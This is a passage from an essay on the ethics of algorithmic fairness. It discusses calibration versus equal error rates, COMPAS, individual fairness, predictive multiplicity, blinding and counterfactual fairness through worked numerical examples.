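Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that the complaint rests on a mistake about what a person's risk is. In Long's example, a teacher grades the final papers of two discussion sections. Every paper deserves an A or a B, but one in five of the Bs the teacher gives should have been an A.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
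| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 2 of 20 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A and got a B, complains that being in that section made the mistake four times as likely. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about the section. A B from this teacher has a 20% chance of being wrong in either section, so Filbert has no reason to prefer section 1. Suppose the teacher had graded section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which 3 were wrong. A B there would then have a 25% chance of being wrong, so Filbert would be better off in section 2, even though section 1's false positive rate would be 15% and section 2's would be 40%.

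The general argument has three premises:

1. A higher false positive rate does not give the members of a group any reason to prefer that they had belonged to the other group.
2. If an inequality gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain of unfair treatment because of it.
3. If nobody can complain of unfair treatment because of an inequality, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

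The example does not quite establish the first premise. A teacher who was equally likely to misread any paper that deserved an A would have the same false positive rate in both sections, so rates of 10% and 40% mean that either the papers or the grading must differ. If the papers that deserve an A are closer to the borderline in section 2, Filbert's paper would have got a B in section 1 too, and Long is right. But if the teacher knows that section 2 is weaker and reads its papers with lower expectations, the same paper might have got an A in section 1. Filbert would then have good reason to prefer section 1, even though a B is equally reliable in both sections. Long's argument is therefore stronger for tools that would give a person the same score whatever their group than for tools that use group membership, as calibration sometimes requires.

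Long also objects to the remedy. If the scores are calibrated and the base rates differ, a court can equalize false positive rates only by holding the two groups to different standards, detaining people in one group while releasing people in the other with the same estimated risk. Similarly, the teacher would have to raise grades in section 2 or lower them in section 1 for reasons unrelated to the papers.

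Long suspects the complaint is attractive because it resembles a sound complaint about lotteries. Suppose a caving trip is safe only for people under six feet tall, and the organisers know that 50 men and 100 women qualify for the 120 places. A fair lottery gives each of them a 30 in 150 chance of missing out, and the organisers could not justify giving men a higher chance than women. The false positive rate is the same kind of fraction, the number of people wrongly excluded divided by the number who qualify. But the organisers know who qualifies, whereas a court has to judge from its evidence who would stay out of trouble.

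### Clear cases and close calls

Error rates can differ between groups just because one group has more clear cases. Dorst's *Bayesian Injustice* describes two groups of applicants who are equally likely to be qualified, where one group's applications are easier to interpret. In a simplified version, each group has 100 applicants, half of them qualified, and the employer hires everyone whose estimated chance of being qualified is above 50%.

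| | Easier to interpret | Harder to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of being qualified | 90% for 50 people, 10% for 50 | 60% for 50 people, 40% for 50 |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 5 of 50 = 10% | 20 of 50 = 40% |
| Unqualified applicants hired | 5 of 50 = 10% | 20 of 50 = 40% |

The estimates are calibrated in both groups, and the employer applies the same threshold to everyone. It still rejects four times as many qualified applicants from the second group, because everyone in that group has an estimate close to the threshold. This is infra-marginality, which also made the error rates differ between Hedden's two rooms of coins. If the employer had only 50 jobs and chose the applicants with the highest estimates, it would hire nobody from the second group, although half of them are qualified.

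The mix of cases can also lower a group's error rate without the tool getting any better. Suppose the police started arresting people in group A almost at random and brought another 1,500 people before the made-up court, and the tool correctly flagged none of them. Group A's false positive rate would fall from 100 of 500 to 100 of 2,000, which is 5%, the same as group B's. The tool would still wrongly flag the same 100 people, and 1,500 others would have been arrested needlessly. It is hard to believe that equal error rates amount to fairness if bad policing can produce them.

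### People without the evidence to clear them

The employer's common threshold does not help the 20 qualified people it rejected from the second group. The philosopher D. G. Grant defends a version of equal error rates on behalf of people like them. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* likens Grant's account to theories of equal opportunity. Disadvantage tends to produce evidence against people, including people who deserve a favourable decision. A tool that counts unemployment as a risk factor may rate someone with few legal ways to earn a living as risky, even if they would never commit a crime. An able student who could not afford a famous university has a less impressive CV.

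Grant defines an error by a person's real risk, whatever happens afterwards. ProPublica looked at defendants who had no new arrest, whereas Grant looks at people whose real risk was low enough to justify release. If the threshold is 50%, flagging someone with a real risk of 30% was an error even if the police later arrested them. This definition deals with the coin example, because an algorithm that reads the labels classifies everyone correctly by their coin's real chance of landing heads. Its error rate is therefore zero in both rooms. Courts and employers cannot observe people's real chances, and their mistakes may fall mainly on people they have poor evidence about.

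Nobody can observe a person's real risk, and the reference class problem casts doubt on whether there is a single number to observe. A court could do its best with the evidence and still be unfair by this standard, with no way to find out. Grant accepts this consequence. The standard also gives the employer little guidance, since the employer cannot tell which of the people it rejected were qualified. Hiring more people from the second group would bring in some qualified applicants but even more unqualified ones. The obvious remedy is to get better evidence about that group, for example by giving its applicants longer interviews.

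The duty to do better where one can resembles the view in Lazar and Stone's *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for advantaged groups. Lazar and Stone think that people who endorse such a model reinforce unjust social structures, especially if earlier injustice explains why it works less well for the disadvantaged. They also hold that a model's predictions can be morally criticised apart from the effects of decisions based on them.

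This standard avoids two of the problems with equal error rates. It gives no reason to add 120 wrong flags in group B, because they would not improve anyone's predictions, and an employer who has already done everything reasonable to assess the second group does not violate it. But the standard needs a definition of "less accurate", since the hypothetical court's tool has lower accuracy in group A even though its flags are equally reliable in both groups. It also needs a limit on how much worse the predictions for advantaged people may reasonably become.

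*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that seem morally different, although both track crime patterns and distribute harms unevenly across demographic groups under conditions of structural injustice. It argues that none of the prevailing theories, including predictive justice, can fully explain the difference. If that is correct, a model's fairness depends only partly on the quality of its predictions.

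### Equal concern for each group

Another defence starts from the decision-maker's attitudes. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Deborah Hellman builds on the idea that the worse a mistake would be, the more evidence a decision needs. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than making them pay damages.

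Hellman treats the balance between false positives and false negatives as evidence of how much each kind of error matters to the people who designed the procedure. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A legal system that followed Blackstone's rule for white defendants and a harsher one for Black defendants would discriminate by race. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. On ProPublica's figures, the ratio for COMPAS is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so it looks as though someone cared more about sparing white defendants than Black defendants.

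Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, similarly argue that fairness depends on a decision-maker's relative concern for people from different groups, not on the outcomes for those groups. In their theory, a decision-maker with unequal concern uses different thresholds for different groups. By the earlier threshold formula, a court that flags everyone with a score above t acts as if a false alarm were t/(1 − t) times as bad as a miss. If it uses a threshold of 0.8 for white defendants and 0.5 for Black defendants, it treats wrongly detaining a white person as four times as bad as a miss, but wrongly detaining a Black person as only as bad as a miss. The court would need a very good reason for that difference.

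Unequal error ratios do not prove that the thresholds differ, however. In the made-up court, a single threshold can produce the tool's ratios of 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. Hellman concedes this point. Even if a court applied the same standard of proof to everyone, its error ratio would be different if the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street than if they arrested only people they had strong reasons to suspect. She concludes that unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness but do not constitute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Babic and Johnson King also treat them as prima facie evidence of unfairness.

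An auditor can often check directly whether an algorithm's users apply different thresholds to different groups. Northpointe used the same boundaries between low, medium and high risk for every race. Unequal concern could still have affected earlier choices, such as which label to predict. Hellman thinks unequal error ratios justify both spending more on checking the data and asking whether a tool compounds an earlier injustice. For example, she cites Mayson's proposal that criminal justice algorithms should use only arrests for serious violent crime, which are probably more reliable than arrests in general. A critic could object that anyone who knows the base rates already has reason to check them. Hellman answers that the error ratios show how the base rates affect people, which makes it more important to get them right.

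### When a flag brings help

The same errors look different when a flag brings a benefit rather than jail or a lost job. Long imagines a government that uses COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. A false positive is then a payment to someone who did not need it. On ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who were not rearrested would receive these payments nearly twice as often as their white counterparts. To equalise these rates, the government would have to set a much higher threshold for Black defendants and refuse some of them money that it gave to white defendants with the same risk. The people with a grievance would be those who needed help and did not get it. COMPAS would miss a much larger share of the white defendants who needed help than of the Black defendants who did.

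Fleisher cites a similar case from the philosopher Clinton Castro, in which a city offers free anger management counselling to defendants at high risk of committing violence. Men commit more violent crime, so a city using a calibrated tool will offer counselling to more men than women who would not have been violent. Few people would call this unfair to men, although a needless offer could deprive someone else of a place if places are scarce.

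False alarms can also differ in severity even when every flag leads to jail. Long accepts that a high false positive rate can damage a whole community, because jailing many people from one community who posed no danger may do more harm than jailing the same number from across a city. Each further wrongful detention may then do more harm than the last, which would justify more caution in that community. But this argument depends on the harm that errors cause, so it would not apply to a harmless flag.

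Scholars also disagree about whose harms to count. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would count harms to everyone in a minority group, including potential victims of crime, who often belong to the same group as the offender. Hellman counts only harms to the people the algorithm scores. Under Huq's approach, a tool with a high false positive rate for Black defendants could still be fair to Black people as a whole if it prevented enough crime against them.

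### What people expect of human employers

Researchers often test human employers for discrimination with audit studies, in which they send employers matching applications that differ only in a trait such as sex. An employer passes if it treats equally qualified men and women alike, which is close to what equal error rates require. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2024) asks whether people also expect employers to be calibrated.

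Suppose that because of past sexism, 60 of 100 male applicants but only 40 of 100 female applicants are qualified for a job. A hiring panel passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 48 of 60 = 80% | 32 of 40 = 80% |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 8 of 40 = 20% | 12 of 60 = 20% |
| People who pass and are qualified | 48 of 56 = 86% | 32 of 44 = 73% |

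A pass means something different for men and women, so the panel is not calibrated. To make a pass equally reliable, it would have to be stricter with women or more lenient with men. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that many people would see no reason of fairness to do this, and derives three claims that cannot all be true:

1. A lack of calibration is not an unfair bias in hiring.
2. Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
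3. A lack of calibration is an unfair bias in sentencing.

Lippert-Rasmussen is confident that algorithms and human employers should meet the same standard, but he is less sure which claim to give up. He leans towards allowing violations of calibration in some cases where base rates differ, but he does not conclude that fairness requires equal error rates instead.

Defenders of calibration could reject the first claim and say that the panel should take more care over everyone, which would make a pass more reliable for both sexes. But until the panel manages that, calibration requires it to treat equally good applications from men and women differently, which an audit study would expose as discrimination. Defenders could instead reject the second claim because the panel judges whether people are qualified now, while a court predicts what they will do. This response seems weaker, since employers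 also care about how people will perform. The comparison weakens the assumption that unequal reliability is unfair in itself, though it does not show that calibration is never required.

### Equal claims and equal chances

In the philosopher John Broome's more general theory, fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to the strength of those claims. If several patients have equal claims to a kidney and there are too few kidneys, a hospital can at least give each patient an equal chance of getting one. According to Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Sune Holm applies this theory to algorithms. On his account, each fairness criterion gives equal chances to a set of people with equal claims. If everyone who would not reoffend has an equal claim to release, a court that cannot identify these people can be fair to them by equalising false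 positive rates. Holm thinks that claims depend on what people are like or will do, not on what a tool predicts about them, which favours equal error rates over equal predictive values.

Castro and Loi reply that equal error rates across groups do not give individuals equal chances of error. A website might guess from a visitor's data whether to show advertisements in English or Spanish. The same data always produce the same guess, so each visitor's chance of a wrong guess is either zero or one, even if the error rate for their group is 20%. Even when a tool involves real chance, error rates that are equal by sex and by race can hide a higher chance of error for Black women. Castro and Loi leave open whether fairness might require equal chances for statistical individuals, such as the average man who will repay a loan.

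Their objection defeats Holm's argument as they reconstruct it, but it also creates a problem for Long. Long says Filbert's risk was 20%, not 40%, but both numbers are rates for a set of papers. If the teacher would always give Filbert's paper a B, neither number is Filbert's own chance of error. Long can say that 20% is the chance of error given what the teacher knew, which matters for judging the teacher. But Filbert knows the paper deserved an A, and so has less reason to accept 20% as a description of what happened.

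*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also considers fairness in terms of the risks a procedure imposes on people. It starts from equal error rates in criminal trials but looks for a fair way to allocate the risk of misclassification. Such a view would have to explain how much risk a particular innocent defendant faces, which a group's error rate does not measure.

### Conditions of fairness or evidence about it

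Fleisher thinks both sides have misunderstood what the criteria are for. Researchers treat a criterion as necessary for fairness when they call a tool unfair for violating it, and as sufficient when they build it into a tool to make it fair. Fleisher argues that both uses of every proposed criterion, including calibration, have counterexamples. If a city recommends removing lead paint from every house because the work is cheap and missing a poisoned house could be disastrous, it gives every house the maximum score. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the same score corresponds to different rates of lead paint for Black and white homeowners, but nobody has reason to complain.

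On Fleisher's alternative, a violation can be evidence of unfairness, as fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of murder. A murderer might wear gloves, and an innocent person might have left the fingerprints, but a detective should still look for them. The strength of the evidence depends on what else the investigator knows. Suppose consumers use a credit score to judge whether they can afford a loan, and repayment rates differ between groups. A fair score should mean the same thing for everyone, so we would expect its error rates to differ between groups, and the difference would not be a sign of unfairness. For COMPAS, Fleisher thinks the unequal false positive rates matter more than the calibrated scores because they concern who is needlessly imprisoned.

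This account also answers Long's objection that raising white defendants' scores until the false positive rates match would do nothing for Black defendants. Fleisher calls raising scores this way "news management", because it changes the evidence without changing what it is evidence of. That is a reason not to force the rates to match, but it does not show that unequal rates are uninformative.

The main rival is contextualism, which holds that fairness requires different criteria in different settings. Some contextualists think that a school giving cash to pupils at risk of dropping out must have equal error rates for Black and white pupils. Fleisher objects that if the school gave more help to Black pupils to redress past wrongs, the rates would differ but the scheme would still be fair. People who reject affirmative action will not accept this example. Fleisher's other example is harder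 to reject. A school could give the money to every pupil, which would clearly be fair whatever the criterion's exact requirements.

The evidence account runs into difficulty when base rates differ. Nearly every useful calibrated tool then has unequal error rates, whether or not it is fair. Fleisher says that evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis makes the evidence probable, so finding unequal error rates should hardly change anyone's mind about whether the tool is fair. Fleisher replies that the difference in base rates is itself evidence of injustice, and rejects separating an algorithm's own bias from that of the system around it. The separation still helps in deciding what to fix. Different base rates explain much, but not all, of the gap that ProPublica found in false positive rates. The part they explain is a reason to examine why Black defendants had more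 new arrests, and the rest is a reason to examine how COMPAS scores people.

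## Treating like cases alike: individual fairness and arbitrary decisions

Most of the criteria so far compare groups, and a tool can satisfy them while treating particular people badly. Suppose a college admits majority and minority applicants at the same rate, but assesses the majority carefully and chooses among the minority by lottery. A minority applicant may then lose a place to a much weaker one from the same group. Computer scientists proposed individual fairness to rule out cases like this. It requires an algorithm to treat similar people similarly.

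### A limit on unequal treatment

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this idea into a formula. For any two people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between the two people, from 0 if they are alike in every way that matters for the decision to 1 if they are completely different. M(x) gives x's chance of each possible outcome, and D measures how far apart two people's chances are. If the only outcomes are getting a loan or not, D is the difference between their chances of getting it. Mathematicians call this kind of limit a Lipschitz condition.

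Fleisher's *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* gives an example of two college applicants who have similar grades and test scores and went to the same school, but one comes from a less wealthy family. If wealth is irrelevant to admission, the distance between them might be 0.01. An algorithm that gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other a 0.7 chance breaks the rule, because the 0.2 difference in their chances is greater than the 0.01 distance between them. If the richer applicant keeps the 0.9, the other must get at least 0.89.

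The formula also rules out most sharp thresholds. Suppose a bank lends to everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 70%. Carla's estimate is 71% and Deepak's is 69%. A regulator has set the distance between two applicants at ten times the gap between their estimates, up to a maximum of 1, so Carla and Deepak are 0.2 apart. But their chances of getting a loan differ by 1, because Carla is certain to get one and Deepak is certain not to. To comply, the bank could use a lottery in which the chance of a loan rises steadily from 0% at an estimate of 65% to 100% at an estimate of 75%. Carla would then have a 60% chance and Deepak a 40% chance.

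Other rules would also satisfy the regulator, including one that gives every applicant the same chance. Dwork and colleagues let the bank choose whichever permitted rule costs it least. Some people will find the lottery fairer than the threshold, since two points on an uncertain estimate are a poor reason to treat Carla and Deepak so differently. But sharp cutoffs can be useful. Fleisher cites the objection that a legal principle of this kind would forbid a minimum driving age, because someone a day too young hardly differs from someone a day older.

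### Who decides who is similar

This approach depends entirely on the distance measure. Dwork and colleagues would ideally like it to capture who is truly similar, but expect that in practice it will be society's best approximation. They suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that it should be public. The main objection is that choosing the measure already settles what fairness requires. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes defining the measure as itself a fairness problem.

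Fleisher illustrates the objection with two universities. The first trains an algorithm on its past decisions, which favoured white applicants. The algorithm predicts success well because racism on campus harms Black students' results. The second university adds points to Black applicants' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, because they have less access to preparation and the test may be biased. It might regard a white applicant with 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250 as similar. Each university can define a distance between applicants under which it treats similar applicants similarly. Anyone who thinks the first university is worse therefore needs a moral view about when race may count, which the formula does not provide.

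Philosophers have long made the same complaint about the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. The maxim is also too weak to define fairness, because a college that rejected every applicant would satisfy it. An able applicant could still object to being rejected, but not on the grounds that anyone else was treated better.

Eva objects to deriving the distance from data by counting people as similar when they share the traits that best predict the outcome. A second algorithm would have to choose the traits, and someone would have to check that it was fair. Using individual fairness for that check would require another distance measure, and so on without end.

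*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes asking a fair-minded human arbiter which people are similar, then generalising from a limited number of answers. Fleisher replies that arbiters may share biases they are unaware of. Combining many people's answers cancels out random mistakes, but not a prejudice that most of them have. Fleisher also doubts that a single number can always capture similarity. An admissions officer may be unable to rank one applicant's musical talent against another's success in overcoming hardship, and may still be unable to if the first applicant turns out to be slightly more talented. If the two qualities had a common scale, that small improvement would break the tie.

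These objections show that individual fairness cannot define fairness, but it can help enforce a view of fairness reached in some other way. Once a regulator has decided what matters, it can use the formula to apply that decision to every pair of applicants. Banks and colleges already judge who is similar when they use credit scores and admissions procedures. Publishing the similarity measure would at least let others challenge it.

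### Similar individuals in unequal groups

Individual fairness can conflict with equal selection rates when the groups differ in the relevant traits. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which a minority makes up a tenth of the population and most of its members have low credit scores. With 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| | Low credit score | High credit score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 90 | 10 | 100 |
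| Majority | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Suppose a lender advertises a good loan to people with high credit scores and a worse one to people with low scores. It treats similar people alike, but only 10% of the minority have high scores and see the good offer, compared with 90% of the majority. Now suppose a regulator also requires equal selection rates for the two groups. Let a be the chance that someone with a low score sees the good offer, and b the chance for someone with a high score. The average chance is 0.9a + 0.1b in the minority and 0.1a + 0.9b in the majority. These are equal only if a equals b, so the lender would have to ignore credit scores.

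But without that second requirement, a hostile lender could replace the worse offer with an insulting message meant to drive people away. It would lose 90% of its minority customers and only 10% of its majority customers while still treating similar people alike. Dwork and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the selection rates equal and applying the formula strictly only within each group. Another option is to adjust the distances so that the strongest members of the minority count as similar to the strongest members of the majority, because the original measure may miss potential that people have had no chance to develop.

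Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the real disagreement is about why the groups differ. If a college thinks that disadvantage costs one group an average of 100 SAT points, it can treat a score of 1500 from that group as equal to 1600 from the other. The same belief could justify equal admission rates. If the college thinks the gap reflects free choices, it has no such reason for either adjustment.

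Binns is right that the two kinds of measure can serve the same moral aim, but they can conflict even when everyone agrees on what caused a gap in scores. If disadvantage explains 100 points of a 150-point gap, correcting for it leaves 50 points, which the college would also have to ignore to admit both groups at equal rates.

### Judged by what other people did

An individually fair algorithm still judges people by statistics about others. Binns points out that it gives everyone with the same recorded features the same result, based on what earlier people with those features did. *Differences That Make a Difference* describes an ambitious young woman whose prospective employer expects women to leave their jobs to raise children. She has never considered doing so, and asks not to be judged on the basis of her group.

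Frederick Schauer thinks such judgments are often reasonable. The Harvard Gazette (2003) reports his defence of laws against owning pit bulls, which many American towns passed in the 1980s after a series of attacks. Owners protested that most of their dogs were harmless, but Schauer answers that the breed is more likely to attack and that lawmakers may act on that higher risk. He also points out, in Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), that most people accept the same reasoning when insurers price car insurance.

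Schauer argues, according to a summary of his book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, that sound generalisations are often at least as accurate as individual assessments, because people weigh the facts of individual cases in idiosyncratic ways. Generalisations also take fewer resources to use and lead to more uniform decisions. Individual assessments rely on generalisations too, so a court that gave up statistics would only replace tested generalisations with untested ones.

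Accuracy is not always enough to justify a decision, though. In a well-known thought experiment, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and no evidence shows which one refrained. Many people think a court should not convict any of them on the statistics alone, although each is 99% likely to be guilty. Bail is different because the judge has to assess the defendant's risk rather than decide whether they have already done something. This reasoning is harder to apply to longer sentences for high-risk defendants if sentences are meant to punish what someone did.

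The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that treating people as individuals means avoiding statistics. Munch and Knudsen quote his definition in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*. It says that one person treats another as an individual by using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. By this standard, a judge who ignores an informative risk score fails to treat the defendant as an individual. So does a bank that looks only at applicants' neighbourhoods when it could check their credit records. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lippert-Rasmussen also holds that equality sometimes requires us to ignore differences between individuals. On his view, then, a right to be treated as an individual would not rule out risk scores, and people would not always have good reason to insist on it.

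The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson objects that this definition reduces a complaint about disrespect to a general duty to handle evidence carefully. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, he contrasts the owner of a safe pit bull, who wants a more precise assessment of the dog, with a patient whose doctors see only her weight, and who wants them to respect her as a person. Eidelson thinks this respect requires taking due account of the choices by which people define themselves. He says explicitly in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) that it does not require giving up generalisation.

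Munch and Knudsen discuss a case that fits this account, in which a college admissions officer discards an application from Muhammad because his name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. The officer treats the group's record as decisive, although Muhammad's behavior is up to him. The COMPAS questionnaire raises a similar problem because it includes a question about whether a defendant's parent ever went to jail, which the defendant did not choose. Eidelson's account would not automatically forbid the question, but a court would also have to consider what the defendant has done with their own life, and a fixed questionnaire may leave much of that out.

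Munch and Knudsen think Eidelson's account misses what is distinctive about the complaint, because wrongly locking someone up disregards their autonomy without necessarily treating them as a mere member of a group. They argue that treating people as individuals means taking notice of them as agents with their own beliefs, desires and intentions. The two accounts seem to lead to similar advice about risk scores, because both give weight to evidence about the person's own conduct.

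### When equally good models disagree

A rejected applicant may also object that an equally accurate algorithm would have accepted them. Suppose two algorithms each make correct yes-or-no predictions for 800 of the same 1,000 people. They never disagree if both are wrong about the same 200 people, but they disagree about 400 if the two groups they are wrong about have no one in common. Their accuracy does not show how often they disagree, and a developer may choose between them for reasons unrelated to the people affected.

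Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured how much similarly accurate models disagree in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), using ProPublica's COMPAS data. One model was only 1% less accurate than the best one but made a different prediction for over 17% of people. Across all the models within that margin, the predictions for 44% of people depended on which model was chosen. Some developers use this freedom to look for a fairer model among equally accurate ones.

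Someone whose result depends on the choice of model has not necessarily been wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank whose data happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted. Its algorithm learns to reject Jamilas, although the name has nothing to do with repayment and is not a proxy for race or any other sensitive trait. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that such arbitrariness is not a moral problem in itself, since a Jamila who is a good risk can borrow elsewhere. It can become one if every lender uses the same tool, because she then cannot borrow at all. Different tools could have the same effect if their developers trained them on the same faulty data.

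Ordinary performance measures would not reveal this problem. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of the same 100,000 creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five refuse about 32 applicants (0.2⁵ of the total). If the lenders all use the same tool, they all refuse the same 20,000. Each lender's error rate is 20% in both cases, and equalising that rate across groups would not help the people whom every lender refuses.

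Tools bought from different companies may still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so models picking wrong answers at random would have agreed only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The researchers also found correlated decisions when models screened CVs.

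Lotteries could restore some independence. If five banks each gave Deepak a separate 40% chance of a loan, he would have a 92% chance of getting at least one. But the banks would have to accept some riskier borrowers in place of safer ones, which they may be unwilling to do.

Creel and Hellman's reason for tolerating a single arbitrary rejection does not apply to courts. A defendant cannot take a bail hearing to a second court that uses a different model, so one arbitrary score may be enough to keep them in jail.

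## Causes and proxies: deciding because of group membership

The simplest way to stop an algorithm from deciding by race or sex is to leave those traits out of its data, which is called blinding. COMPAS is already blinded to race, because its questionnaire has no question about race. Blinding often changes little and can make an algorithm less fair, though it seems impartial and is easy to check.

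### Why leaving race out is not enough

Other traits can carry the same information as group membership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lender whose data contain no racial labels. The algorithm learns that an applicant's postcode predicts repayment, and where housing is segregated, it may refuse many of the Black applicants it would have refused if its data had included race. Deleting postcodes would not help much if incomes and schools also differ by race.

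Blinding can also do harm, as the example of the unlabelled coins in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* shows. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.1 in room A and 0.3 in room B, and the rooms are equally full. The best an algorithm that ignores the rooms can do is give everyone a score of 0.2, which is a third too low for room B and twice the true chance for room A. If heads meant jail, people in room A could fairly complain that blinding made them look more dangerous than they are. The blinded algorithm is also less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.16 compared with 0.15 for one that uses the rooms. Hedden would give up blinding before calibration, but he thinks such cases are often a reason to gather more information so that an algorithm can satisfy both.

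Similar problems arise with real defendants. In *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, Purves and Davis (2023) consider the possibility that unstable housing predicts reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. A tool without access to race has to give housing the same weight for everyone, while a tool with access can use separate "tracks" that weigh each trait by how well it predicts reoffending for each group. Purves and Davis cite research by Skeem and Lowenkamp, who found that access to race preserved a tool's predictive value while reducing the gaps in error rates between groups.

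Separate tracks have a drawback, though, because race alone can decide whether a defendant counts as high risk. Suppose the white track adds two points for each drug conviction and the Black track adds one, because the police target Black people for drug arrests. A score of 10 counts as high risk, and two defendants who differ only in race each have two drug convictions and six points from other traits. The white defendant scores 10 and the Black defendant scores 8, so only the white defendant counts as high risk. This example seems to refute Deborah Hellman's claim that tracks affect people only remotely.

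Purves and Davis offer a better reason to prefer tracks to separate thresholds. Separate thresholds, such as flagging white defendants at a score of 6 and Black defendants at 8, disadvantage all white defendants from the outset. Tracks could in principle benefit both groups, although some people in each would do worse. Purves and Davis leave open whether this makes separate thresholds wrong.

An inspector who only checks whether race is among the inputs will therefore miss some unfair tools and condemn some fair ones. Hedden instead suggests that an algorithm is unfair to someone because of a trait only if the trait causes or explains how the algorithm treats them. Race could affect how an algorithm treats people without appearing in the data, by affecting where they live and therefore what scores they get.

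### Counterfactual fairness

To test for discrimination, the US Supreme Court advises courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, 2025). *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to algorithms. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group.

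Their example is a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. In a causal diagram, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

race → liking for red cars ← aggressiveness → accidents

The insurer can observe a driver's race and liking for red cars, but not aggressiveness. To put numbers on this, suppose that liking for red equals aggressiveness, plus 2 points for members of the group. A member whose liking is 5 applies for insurance. The test has three steps:

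1. Infer the hidden factors from what is known about the driver. Here, aggressiveness must be 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Change the driver's race in the model and leave aggressiveness at 3.
3. Recalculate everything that race affects. Liking for red falls from 5 to 3.

If the insurer ignores race and charges $100 per point of liking, the driver pays $500 but would have paid $300 as a member of another race, so the price is unfair. An insurer that knows the driver's race can remove this unfairness by subtracting the 2 points and charging $300 in both cases.

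The general definition requires, for every group a′ to which the person might have belonged:

P(prediction if group were a | x, a) = P(prediction if group were a′ | x, a)

Both sides describe the same kind of person, whose actual group is a and whose other recorded features are x. Kusner and colleagues require this because comparing averages could hide serious discrimination. If changing everyone's race would help half of them and hurt the other half equally, the average effect would be zero.

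A developer can satisfy the definition by using only factors that group membership does not affect. Kusner and colleagues tried this to predict first-year grades, using a survey of 21,790 American law students. They believed that race and sex influenced the students' admission test scores, earlier grades and first-year grades, so they could use none of the recorded features. Instead, they assumed that each student had some unmeasured level of knowledge, independent of race and sex, that also influenced all three. They estimated this level and predicted first-year grades from it.

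| Predictor | Typical error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| All features except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Hidden knowledge | 0.929 |
| Hidden factors, with stronger assumptions | 0.918 |

In simulations based on the same causal model, changing students' race altered the predictions of the first two models, though the blinded model's predictions changed less. The other two models' larger errors are hard to interpret because they measure how far their predictions were from first-year grades, which the researchers consider biased.

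The assumption that knowledge is independent of race is a bigger problem. If worse schools have taught some groups less, the assumption is false, and the model will overestimate what some students know. Kusner and colleagues concede that even experiments could not confirm a complete model of this kind, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

The method also resembles demographic parity, a simpler criterion that requires equal selection rates across groups. If the hidden factors have the same distribution in every group, the predictions will too, and a law school with a single threshold will select the same share of each group. Kusner and colleagues welcome this independence between predictions and group membership because it avoids the conflict between the statistical criteria. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two criteria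 are basically equivalent. This view is less favorable to the method because researchers had offered it as a remedy for the faults of demographic parity, including the blatantly unfair choices between individuals that demographic parity can permit.

### Allowing some causal paths

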